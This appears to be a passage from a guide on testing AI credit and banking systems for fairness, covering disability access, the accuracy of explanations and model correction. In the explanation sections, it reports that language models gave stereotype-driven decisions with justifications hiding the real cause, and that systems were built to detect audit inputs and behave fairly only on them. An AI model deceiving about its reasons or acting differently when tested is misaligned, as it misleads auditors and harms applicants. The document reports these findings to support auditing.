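The bank in the first example would start with the overall comparison, which reveals the 18-point gap. It would then examine telephone requests from customers at risk of losing their homes, especially those whose accents its voice agent handles badly. A comparison of standard savings accounts in the app could wait for the rotation. The plan should mark every cell the bank has not reached as "untested", so that nobody mistakes it for a pass. If the bank cannot yet test a cell where mistakes could cause serious harm, it can send customers in that cell to trained staff in the meantime.

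## Testing whether disabled and other excluded customers can use the system

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun went to a branch of the Indian bank ICICI to open an account. Staff insisted that she blink at a camera to prove she was a live person, but injuries from an acid attack had left her unable to blink, NDTV reported. A comparison of the bank's approvals and refusals would leave her out, because she never got as far as a decision.

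If an identity check wrongly stops a larger share of disabled applicants than of others, equal approval rates among those who reach the lending model can hide a large gap in who gets a loan. The lender could find this gap by counting applicants from the first step of the application, but only if it knew which of them were disabled, and it usually doesn't.

### Face and liveness checks

In a typical remote identity check, the customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. A liveness check then tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. The process relies on the customer seeing the screen well enough to line up the pictures, and on her face looking and moving in ways the software can recognise.

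The US General Services Administration tested five commercial remote identity verification products on 3,991 people, who used their own phones and documents. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of attempts and the worst 53.1%. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin unusually often. The researchers did not compare disabled and non-disabled people. They also left out participants who gave up partway through, some for technical reasons, although these are the people an accessibility test most needs to count.

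Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports a 2024 survey of 60 people with scars, birthmarks, facial paralysis and other differences. Among those who had tried face recognition in banking or similar secure apps, 14% said it never worked and only 21% said it worked every time. The organisation recruited respondents through social media and had no comparison group, so these figures are a poor guide to how common the problem is. The individual accounts are still informative. One respondent lost access to a bank account until the bank's head office switched off the face check.

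For blind customers, photographing an identity document can be the hardest part of proving who they are. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) reports interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people about proving their identity to American government services. One lost access to a Social Security account because an automated quality check rejected every photo. There was no accessible explanation of the error and no other way to regain access. Another steadied his phone at elbow height, then ran the picture through text-recognition software to confirm that he had photographed the right side of the card.

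*Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) reports that Prasun took her case to India's Supreme Court, which ruled on 30 April 2025 that the authorities must make digital identity checks accessible. The court issued twenty directives. They include periodic accessibility audits and other ways of proving liveness, according to Dignity & Democracy, a University of Exeter site.

### Voice systems and chatbots

Speech impairments can cause far more recognition errors than dialect differences do. Dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, can follow a stroke or accompany cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight people with the condition. The leading systems had word error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild cases,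 but every system's rate was above 51% for severe cases.

Only two of the speakers had mild dysarthria and four had severe dysarthria, so the averages are not reliable. But the difference is so large that a firm should not draw conclusions about "speech impairments" from one or two testers. Small changes to the set-up also mattered. Instructing OpenAI's older GPT-4o model to transcribe word for word cut its error rate on severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages. Stuttering causes different problems, and *STEAMROLLER* (2026) distinguishes five types of stuttering, including repeated sounds and blocks, that each affect speech recognition differently.

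A text chatbot avoids these errors, but it may not work with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025), in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, examined 106 chatbots on live websites and found that over 80% had at least one critical accessibility issue. Almost 45% of the issues involved missing page structure or incorrect labels. Screen readers use structure and labels to identify headings and buttons. The chatbots still averaged 87 out of 100 for accessibility on Google's automated checker. A chatbot can score well even if a single fault, such as a pop-up window that a keyboard user can't leave, makes the whole service unusable.

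*Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat window that its developers tested with a blind co-author. The window announces when the AI is working, reads out each reply as it arrives, labels who wrote each message and keeps the user's place on the page. These features don't depend on the language model, so testing only the quality of a chatbot's answers would not show whether a blind customer can read them.

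### Time limits and fraud flags

One of Oommen and Sharma's participants described leaving the login page to fetch a one-time code from her email. When she returned, she had to enter everything again, and the site sent a new code. Moving between programs with a screen reader causes the delay, so a longer time limit or a page that keeps her entries would solve the problem.

OfDIA's *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025* (2025) covers all 47 live identity services then certified under a British government scheme. Four of the 17 services that gave reasons why people abandon single-use checks mentioned expired sessions.

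Response time can also act as a proxy for disability when a system uses it to make decisions. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, gives the example of an online test that treats slow answers as a sign of low skill. People who use a screen reader or magnifier take longer to answer, especially if the test is badly designed.

Fraud detection can create the same problem. Some systems check for unusual typing rhythms, mouse movements or pasted text. Dictation software enters whole sentences at once, and a blind customer may never use a mouse. In the OfDIA survey, 12 services named suspicion of fraud among the most common reasons for failed checks. The survey doesn't show how many of those customers were honest or how many used assistive software, so it can't be used to estimate how often such software triggers a flag. A firm can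 run a matched test to see whether assistive software raises fraud scores, by submitting the same honest application with a keyboard, dictation software and a screen reader, then comparing the scores.

### Reaching a person

In the OfDIA survey, 52% of the services that use biometrics offer another route to customers who don't want to use them. Only 47% of all the services surveyed offer support by telephone or in person. Some services sell to other businesses that run their own helplines, so these figures may understate the help available to customers.

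The accessible alternative needs testing too. One of Oommen and Sharma's participants went to a Social Security office and found a terminal with no braille or raised buttons. She had to bring a friend and say her Social Security number out loud, because she couldn't see the screen. If a firm's accessible alternative is to visit a branch, customers may face barriers there too.

### Why group statistics work poorly for disability

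Trewin argues that disability differs from characteristics such as sex because it takes so many forms. She imagines 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them disabled, of whom five use assistive technology that makes them slow on an online test. If the test excludes all five and everyone else has a 60% chance of passing, 27 of the 50 disabled applicants pass (54%), compared with 570 of the other 950 (60%). The ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, and a gap of six points in such a small group could easily be chance, so comparing the two pass rates could miss the exclusion of all five.

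Splitting disabled customers by type of disability would help only if the firm had the data and enough people of each type, and it rarely has either. OfDIA's questionnaire, for example, does not list disability among the demographic data a service might collect. Customers also have reasons not to disclose a disability. Many people told FCA researchers that they felt embarrassed about their circumstances or feared a worse deal, according to Grant Thornton's *Vulnerable customers*. Their fear is reasonable, because in a field experiment cited by Trewin, mentioning a disability in a job application reduced positive responses by 26%.

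Disabilities also combine and change, which a yes-or-no field for disability would not record. A sound-based alternative to a picture puzzle helps a blind customer but not one who is also deaf. One respondent to the Face Equality International survey has a condition that comes and goes, and face recognition works for them only some of the time.

Trewin suggests that individual fairness may suit such cases better, because testers can check whether similar people get similar results without knowing who is disabled. The measure of similarity must not include anything that disability affects, such as the time taken. For access, it is simpler and more useful to ask whether a particular person can finish a particular task with particular equipment and, if not, what stops her.

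### Literacy, language, connections and digital skills

Many customers without a disability face the same barriers. In an online survey of 2,000 British adults in April 2026, 17% of vulnerable adults had left a banking or payment task unfinished, compared with 5% of others, according to The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers*. Only 32% of people with low capability, which includes poor literacy and digital skills, felt that firms met their needs well. An online survey misses people who don't use the internet, so those with the fewest digital skills probably fare worse.

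In the OfDIA survey, the most common reason services gave for abandoned single-use checks was that people did not understand how to complete them. Almost half the services operated in only one language. Other people lacked the right documents, and only three services accepted vouching, in which someone confirms the identity of a customer they know.

OfDIA did not offer a lost connection as a possible reason, so the survey provides no figure for it. Testers can slow the connection and cut it off midway to see whether the customer can resume or has to start again. To test for language and literacy barriers, a firm needs testers who read at the relevant level, because a fluent colleague pretending to struggle will not notice the same obstacles.

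### Four ways to test access

The usual technical standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes. They set testable requirements at three levels (A, AA and AAA), and most organisations aim for AA. Software can check only some of them, so a firm needs other methods as well:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check against WCAG | Missing labels, poor contrast and similar faults across many pages | Whether a label makes sense or a customer can finish the task |
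| Expert review | Confusing reading order, keyboard traps, unhelpful error messages | Problems that arise from customers' own settings and habits |
| Task trial with disabled people | Where people get stuck, and why | Rare barriers, and how common each failure is |
| Live measures | How many customers give up or ask for help at each step | Why they left, who they were, and anyone who never started |

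The automated check should come before the trial, so that participants don't spend their time finding unlabelled buttons. *ScreenAudit* (2025) extends this check by using language models to look for screen-reader errors in mobile apps. In its evaluation, accessibility specialists examined each screen before seeing the software's report. Firms' reviewers should do the same, because if they read the report first, they may look only for the faults it lists.

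No WCAG check would have detected Prasun's problem. The instruction to blink could have had perfect contrast and a correct label, and she would still have failed. A task trial finds such barriers if the firm recruits people likely to face them.

Participants should use their own equipment, with their usual software versions, speech speeds and shortcuts. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) describes a trial with 15 screen-reader users on an unfamiliar shopping site. Sessions lasted up to 90 minutes, and the researchers tested only one site to avoid tiring people. A bank might similarly limit its test to three tasks, such as opening an account, passing the identity check and challenging a refusal, and ask participants to attempt them without help.

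After launch, the firm should record where customers abandon the process and when they ask for help. Two-thirds of the services in the OfDIA survey measured abandonment, but only 55% of those collected the reasons for it. Few requests for help can mean that the service works well or that customers cannot find the telephone number.

### What three failures in twelve can show

If 12 disabled customers try to pass a bank's identity check and three fail, the failure rate in the trial is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. The bank can reasonably rule out a true failure rate as low as one in 50 for disabled customers, but it cannot tell whether the rate is one in ten or one in two.

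The trial also does not establish a gap between groups. If 12 non-disabled customers all succeed, the only failures among the 24 people are three disabled customers. Chance alone would put all three failures in the disabled group about 11% of the time.

The bank learns far more from watching what happened than from the overall failure rate. Suppose four of the 12 participants use screen readers, four use voice control and four use magnifiers, and all three failures occur among the screen-reader users, at the same unlabelled button. The bank then knows the cause, and that the button will obstruct other screen-reader users. One failure would have justified fixing it. The overall rate of 25% means little, because it depends on how many users of each tool the bank invited.

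A small trial can miss a serious problem even when every participant passes. If the check fails 20% of disabled customers, all 12 participants in a trial will still pass about 7% of the time. A trial of that size has a 72% chance of including someone affected by a barrier that 10% of disabled customers face, but only an 11% chance if 1% face it. Several small trials, with repairs between them and different participants each time, will therefore usually find more barriers than one large trial.

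### The European Accessibility Act

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many consumer services in the EU, including online shops and consumer banking, to be accessible. For banking, the requirements cover identification methods, security and payments. Banks must also explain their services in language no harder than upper intermediate (B2 on the European scale).

In *EAA*, an accessibility consultancy's review of the European Accessibility Act's first year, Wilson (2026) stresses that whether the Act applies depends on where customers are, so a British bank with customers in France has to comply. Service providers with fewer than ten staff and less than €2 million in turnover are exempt. A transitional period for services already in use ends in June 2030. Wilson also reports that the Act's technical standard moved from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2 in September 2026, which added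 nine criteria.

The first important ruling concerned the French supermarket chain Carrefour. Two associations of disabled people had complained that blind customers could not use its website. Carrefour replied that it met 71% of France's accessibility standard, about twice its score three years earlier. In June 2026 a court in Caen gave it six months to make its website and app accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day it is late, according to *El 71% de accesibilidad no te salva* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). The court judged whether customers could use the service, and did not accept effort or improvement as a substitute. Firms should therefore be wary of reporting their accessibility as a percentage.

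A parallel case against another retailer, Auchan, failed, although its website fell short in 9 of the 13 areas that disabled testers assessed. The court applied a turnover threshold of €250 million from an older French law, and the associations have appealed. Enforcement by regulators is at an early stage. France's consumer protection authority is inspecting online shops and expects its first results in early 2027, according to Deboisière (2026), in *Accessibilité numérique*.

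### Reasonable adjustments in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a practice puts disabled people at a substantial (more than minor or trivial) disadvantage, the provider must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. It must also supply aids where reasonable, such as information in another format, and cannot charge the customer for the adjustment.

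This duty suits access problems better than the law on indirect discrimination does, because a claimant doesn't have to compare approval rates. It is also anticipatory, meaning that a bank has to consider disabled customers in general before any of them complains. The bank therefore cannot excuse a liveness check that some disabled customers can't pass by saying that nobody had mentioned the problem. The Act treats severe disfigurement as a disability, so the duty covers many people with facial differences.

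Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on its cost, its practicality and the firm's resources. A large bank would struggle to justify not offering a staffed video call to someone who cannot blink. It could more easily justify not redesigning a supplier's face-recognition model, provided that it offered an alternative. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) notes that developers train many biometric systems on people without disabilities. A buyer should ask about this before signing a contract.

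Adjustments also have to last. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA has praised "tell-us-once" systems, which record a customer's needs and account for them in every later contact. Without such a system, a customer who has arranged to skip the face check may be asked to take it again when she changes her address.

### The cost of another route, and the help that AI gives

Cost was among the most common obstacles to inclusion that services reported to OfDIA. It may be modest for a large firm. If a lender receives 100,000 applications a year, 3% of applicants need a staffed identity check, and each check costs £20, the total is £60,000, or 60p per application. A lender with 1,000 applications would pay £600 for its 30 checks, but would still have to keep someone trained and available. Small firms may do better to share a service or require one from their supplier.

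Security is a more serious objection, because fraudsters will look for the weakest route. The telephone, which several of Oommen and Sharma's participants relied on, is riskier now that AI can imitate voices. But closing the telephone route does not remove the risk, because blind people who cannot use the official process hand their documents and passwords to helpers, or read out private numbers in public. A staffed route with its own strong checks is safer than these workarounds.

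AI also removes barriers by captioning speech for deaf people and describing images for blind people. One of Oommen and Sharma's participants said AI had made her more independent. The Payments Association found that vulnerable adults adopt AI and digital banking tools faster than other customers. Yet when asked what they most wanted improved, 39% chose easier access to a human, the most common answer.

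For people who find travel difficult, an accessible app can be much better than a branch. In 35 American states, more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to reach a Social Security office. In early 2025, while it was closing offices, the Social Security Administration announced that many people who could not verify their identity online would have to come in person. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare. Testing the online check with disabled claimants before removing the telephone option would have shown how many of them needed to use the telephone.

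## Testing whether explanations are accurate and understood

When a lender refuses an application, it usually has to give a reason. That reason can be wrong, because the lender may have to reconstruct it from a model that combines hundreds of inputs. It can also be correct but useless to the customer.

Customers, employees and auditors need different things from an explanation. A customer wants to know whether the company made a mistake and how she could get a different answer. Mary Louis, for example, needed to know that SafeRent's score ignored her record of paying rent, because that record was her best argument. An employee reviewing a refusal needs to know which facts led to it and what information the model lacked. An auditor looking for proxies mainly needs to know which reasons recur across refusals, and in which groups.

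A single explanation is unlikely to serve all of them. In an experiment with more than 160 online workers, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019, *Explaining Models*) found that the style of explanation that best exposes a problem affecting a whole model may differ from the one that best exposes unequal treatment in a single case.

### Apple Card: lawful decisions, poor answers

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He wrote that customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

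The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if only one holds the loans and cards. When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank could point to lawful reasons such as income, debt and missed payments. But the bank had failed to get these reasons across to its customers, and the department faulted its customer service and lack of transparency, which had damaged trust in its decisions.

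### How firms produce reasons

The simplest credit model is a scorecard, which awards points for each characteristic and adds them up. The lender can find its reasons for rejecting an applicant by comparing her points with the average for people who only just pass. Suppose she gets 15 points for her level of debt and 30 for her job, while those people get 40 and 35 on average. She falls 25 points short on debt and five short on her job, so debt is the main reason.

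The effect of each factor is harder to isolate in newer models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a conventional scorecard gives the same points for using 85% of a credit limit whether the borrower has a spotless 15-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. A machine-learning model can treat the two cases differently, so there is no fixed number of points to subtract.

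Many firms use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among the model's inputs. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whom its model gives a risk score above 55. The reference applicant, whom the lender approved, scores 20, and the new applicant scores 90. A missed payment adds 30 points to the new applicant's score. Her short credit history and high card balance add nothing separately but 40 points together.

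The analyst starts with the reference applicant and switches the inputs to the new applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch raises the score. He repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. The missed payment adds 30 points in all six orders. The card balance adds 40 in the three orders where it comes after the short history and nothing in the other three, so its average is 20. The short history also gets 20, and the three values add up to the 70-point gap. In general, the value for input *j* is

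φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the new applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The factorials give the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

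Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. It groups related inputs into factors a customer would recognise, such as "credit history", then names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. If the model treats a card balance above £3,000 as high and the applicant owes £5,000, the lender can tell her that she would have been approved with £2,000 less debt. This is easy to act on, but there is usually more than one such change. A longer credit history would also have got her the loan, but she can only wait for that. She might also pay off the card with another loan, which could raise her risk score again. The lender has to limit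 its search to changes that people can make, and account for their side effects.

### Testing a reason by changing it

The most direct test of accuracy is to correct the stated reason and run the application through the model again. In the example, the missed payment has the largest Shapley value, but correcting it would not get the applicant a loan:

| Stated reason | Shapley value | Score with this problem corrected | Score if this were the only problem |
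|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 30 | 60 (refused) | 50 (approved) |
| High card balance | 20 | 50 (approved) | 20 (approved) |
| Short credit history | 20 | 50 (approved) | 20 (approved) |

The last two columns correspond to tests called *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the analyst removes the stated reason. The card balance is the better explanation by this test, because removing it lowers the score by 40 points, compared with 30 for the missed payment. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when the analyst keeps only the stated reason, and by this test the missed payment is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a firm that reports "accurate explanations" should say which test it used.

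The researchers argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice. American refusal notices are partly meant to help people find errors and improve their applications. If the high card balance in the example were a data error, a notice that named only the missed payment would give the applicant no reason to check the balance. This is an argument against ranking reasons by Shapley value, although the researchers don't consider it conclusive.

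Correcting one reason at a time can also mislead. Suppose another model adds 40 points to an applicant's score if she has a short history, a high balance or both. If she has both, correcting only one leaves the 40 points in place, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The analyst should therefore correct reasons together as well as one at a time.

The choice of reference applicant can also change the main reason given for a decision. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of her available credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, her missed payment was the leading reason. Compared with those who had similar payment problems but used less credit (27% on average), her use of credit became the leading reason, even though her record and the model were the same.

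US guidance allows a firm to compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison group close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. A firm should choose the comparison group before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the one that produces the least embarrassing reason.

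### Comparing accuracy between groups

Some explanation methods build a simple imitation of a complex model and take the reasons from the imitation. Its *fidelity* is how often it reaches the same decision as the original. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this separately for each group. One of their measures is the gap between the average and the worst-served group:

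gap = fidelity for everyone − lowest fidelity for any group.

One study tested four explanation methods on data about incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. One method, LIME, fits a simple formula that approximates the model's behaviour around each person's case. Fidelity measures how closely the explanation matches the model. When LIME explained a neural network trained on the law students' data, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. Overall fidelity was above 85% in every test, so a firm that checked only the average would have missed both gaps. For logistic regression, a simpler type of model, the gaps were 2.0 and 2.4 points.

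SHAP, a widely used tool for calculating Shapley values, showed no gap when it used every input, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs. This is a concern for lenders, whose notices usually name only a few reasons. Retraining LIME to focus on the cases it explained badly reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same measures. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) also considers complexity and stability, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they refer to a man or a woman. Explanations for one group may be harder to follow or change more when the data change slightly. High fidelity does not prove that the reasons are accurate, because an imitation can reach the right decision for the wrong reason. A firm should also run the correction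 test on a sample from each group.

### When a language model explains its own decision

If a firm asks a language model to assess an application and explain its decision, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what caused the decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and others in which models gave answers driven by stereotypes and often justified them without mentioning the detail that had influenced them.

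A matched test can expose a false explanation. The analyst changes the fact given as the reason for the decision, then separately changes a fact missing from the explanation, such as the applicant's name. If only the second change alters the decision, the stated reason was false.

A safer arrangement is to let a conventional model make the decision, calculate the reasons from that model, and use the language model only to write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned Shapley values into a refusal letter. The main reason was a requested loan term of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The researchers checked the letter's figures, whether each factor counted for or against the applicant, and the factors' order of importance. All matched the calculation. A lender could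 run the same checks on every letter before sending it, but any fault in the Shapley values would carry over into the letter.

### An accurate reason can hide a proxy

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, which is true of 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Every refusal letter gives the same reason, "length of residence". The reason is accurate, because changing the length of residence changes the decision. But no customer could tell from her own letter that the lender refuses members of B three times as often. If she checked the date she moved in, she would find no error to correct.

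In the United States, the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B lets lenders give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

An auditor can learn more from the same letters by counting how often each reason appears in each group. If length of residence is the leading reason for 15% of refusals in A and 50% in B, it is an obvious candidate for the test within groups. The explanations cannot replace that test, because they show only that the model relies on length of residence and not whether it should.

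Explanations can sometimes reveal unfairness that outcome tests miss. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two applicants who differ only in their group. Both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. If both had more debt, the model might reject that applicant and still approve the other.

An auditor should be wary of explanations that come from the firm under investigation. Popoola and Sheppard recount that researchers have deliberately fooled both SHAP and LIME. These tools test a model with artificial applications, so a dishonest developer can build a system that detects those applications and treats them fairly while still discriminating against real applicants. They conclude that explanations calculated after the fact cannot be used to certify that a model is fair.

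### Whether customers can spot a mistake

The best evidence on whether customers can use explanations comes from an FCA research note. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 British adults online. Each judged five invented credit decisions and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right. In the other three, an algorithm had wrongly refused someone:

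- Its data showed a debt collection that was not in the applicant's profile.
- It relied entirely on the applicant's past debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. Another listed only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. A third combined features of both, and the last added the algorithm's exact rule. The table shows how many judgements were correct:

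| Explanation | All five decisions | Wrong data | Reliance on one factor | Relevant facts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Factors used | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Combination | 78% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Combination and exact rule | 75% | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Participants found the data error easily whichever explanation they saw. But seeing how the algorithm worked made them worse at noticing that it performed badly, and seeing the exact rule made them worse still. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants started checking whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule was sensible.

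Participants did not notice this effect. Of those who saw only the list of data, 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. A firm that asked customers which explanation they preferred could therefore choose one that helps them less.

The experiment was artificial because participants judged strangers' applications and the researchers used their own simplified model to decide which refusals were wrong. None of the errors involved a proxy, but the results cast doubt on whether customers will find proxies themselves.

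#### Testing understanding by group and channel

Popoola and Sheppard note that no existing measure captures whether different groups can equally understand and act on explanations. Comparing how often each group judges decisions correctly, as in the FCA experiment, may be a practical way to measure this. Participants aged 18 to 24 judged 77% of decisions correctly, the lowest share of any age group, while men and women did about equally well. Everyone took part online, so the results provide little evidence about people who hear their reasons over the telephone.

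A firm could show customers sample refusals, some with a planted error, and ask whether anything is wrong and what they would do next. The sample needs to include correct refusals because a customer who challenges everything would catch every planted error. The firm can test whether a customer's next step is useful by making that change to the application and running it through the model again.

Suppose 70% of app users choose a useful step, compared with 45% of people who hear the same reasons by telephone. With 200 people in each channel, the margin of error for the difference is about nine percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap. Callers may have trouble remembering a list they cannot reread, and the firm could test whether a follow-up text message helps. It should also compare customer groups within each channel, including people who use screen readers or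 read English as a second language.

### Rights to an explanation

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons. It generally has 30 days to send them or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, so saying that the applicant missed the pass mark isn't enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The separate Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notices for some insurance and employment decisions, and Colorado's SB 26-189 will add state rights to reasons in January 2027.

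In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, covered the proper use of the sample forms on which many lenders base their notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The legal group NCLC points out that the withdrawal notice covered 67 documents, contained no criticism of their content, and left open the possibility that some would be reinstated. The duties come from the statute and Regulation B, and the 2026 rule that abolished the effects test left them in place. A lender still cannot excuse a vague or false reason by pointing to the complexity of its model.

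Britain has no equivalent rule specific to AI explanations in finance. Belton and colleagues note that the Consumer Duty does require firms to meet customers' information needs and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret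 must submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in that it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a bank, insurer or public body uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, the affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the Digital Omnibus postponed. But that chapter contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027, so customers probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then.

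## Correcting an unfair system

Before changing anything, a firm needs to know which part of the process produces the gap in approvals. It can find out by rerunning past applications with one part changed at a time. In the invented lender's case, the identity check wrongly stopped 100 applicants from group A and only 20 from group B, and staff reversed 5% of refusals in group A and 10% in group B. If the check had stopped only 20 people from group A, the gap would have fallen from 6.9 percentage points to 2. If staff had instead reversed 10% of group A's refusals, the gap would have fallen only to 5.1 points, so the lender should repair the identity check first.

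The lender could also close the gap by approving members of A at lower scores. The totals would match, but the people stopped by the check would still have no loan, and other members of A would be approved more easily than members of B with the same risk.

| Source of the gap | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An input | It predicts little within each group | Remove it, or limit it to its effect within groups |
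| The target | People with equal scores differ in what the decision is really about, such as illness | Predict something closer to it |
| The data | One group has few records, or past decisions distorted them | Collect more data, reweight or repair them |
| The threshold | The gap changes sharply when the cut-off moves | Move the cut-off for everyone |
| A channel | Similar requests fail more often by that route | Repair the route |
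| A rule outside the model | The gap appears before or after scoring | Change or drop the rule |

A firm that treats every gap as a modelling problem will miss some simple fixes. Earnest, for example, could drop its automatic refusals based on immigration status without building a new model.

### Changing the data, the training or the decision

If the fault does lie in the model, developers can correct the data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the decisions afterwards.

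The simplest correction is to remove an input. Many American lenders rely on drop-one analysis, which removes inputs one at a time. With 30 inputs, this method produces only 30 alternatives, although there are over a billion ways to choose which inputs to keep. Removing an input also discards any real information it carries, such as how the employer's closure affected repayment in the south.

Sometimes a developer can keep an input but make it less detailed. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's review of an online lending platform, gives the example of how long a customer has had a credit account. If the model treats all accounts older than 120 months alike, the input becomes less useful for identifying older customers.

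*Reweighting* changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose 800 of 1,000 borrowers in A and 600 of 1,000 in B repaid. For group *g* and outcome *y*, the developer gives each case the weight

P(*g*) × P(*y*) ÷ P(*g*, *y*).

Each borrower's weight is the share of cases that would have their combination of group and repayment outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Borrowers who repaid get a weight of 0.875 in group A and 1.17 in group B, and those who defaulted get 1.5 in A and 0.75 in B. In the weighted data, both groups repay 70% of the time, so an input that only reveals someone's group no longer helps the model predict repayment.

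Reweighting suits data that prejudice has distorted, such as the decisions of underwriters who favoured group A although both groups repaid equally well. If group B actually defaults more often, the reweighted model will underestimate B's risk of default and overestimate A's. Reweighting may also fail in use, as it did when Amsterdam tried a reweighted model on live welfare applications.

Upstart, the platform that Relman Colfax reviewed, changed one of its model's inputs instead. The model groups colleges by their graduates' average income. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart now compares each "minority-serving" college only with other minority-serving colleges. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 elsewhere. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000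 is 10% above the average for its group, so it counts the same as a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. The change helps all graduates of minority-serving colleges, whatever their race, but not Black graduates of other colleges.

A *fairness penalty* changes what the training program tries to achieve. Ordinary training looks for the model *f* with the smallest average error. With a penalty, it minimises

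(1 ÷ *n*) Σ ℓ(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*)) + λ × |*s̄*ₐ − *s̄*ᵦ|.

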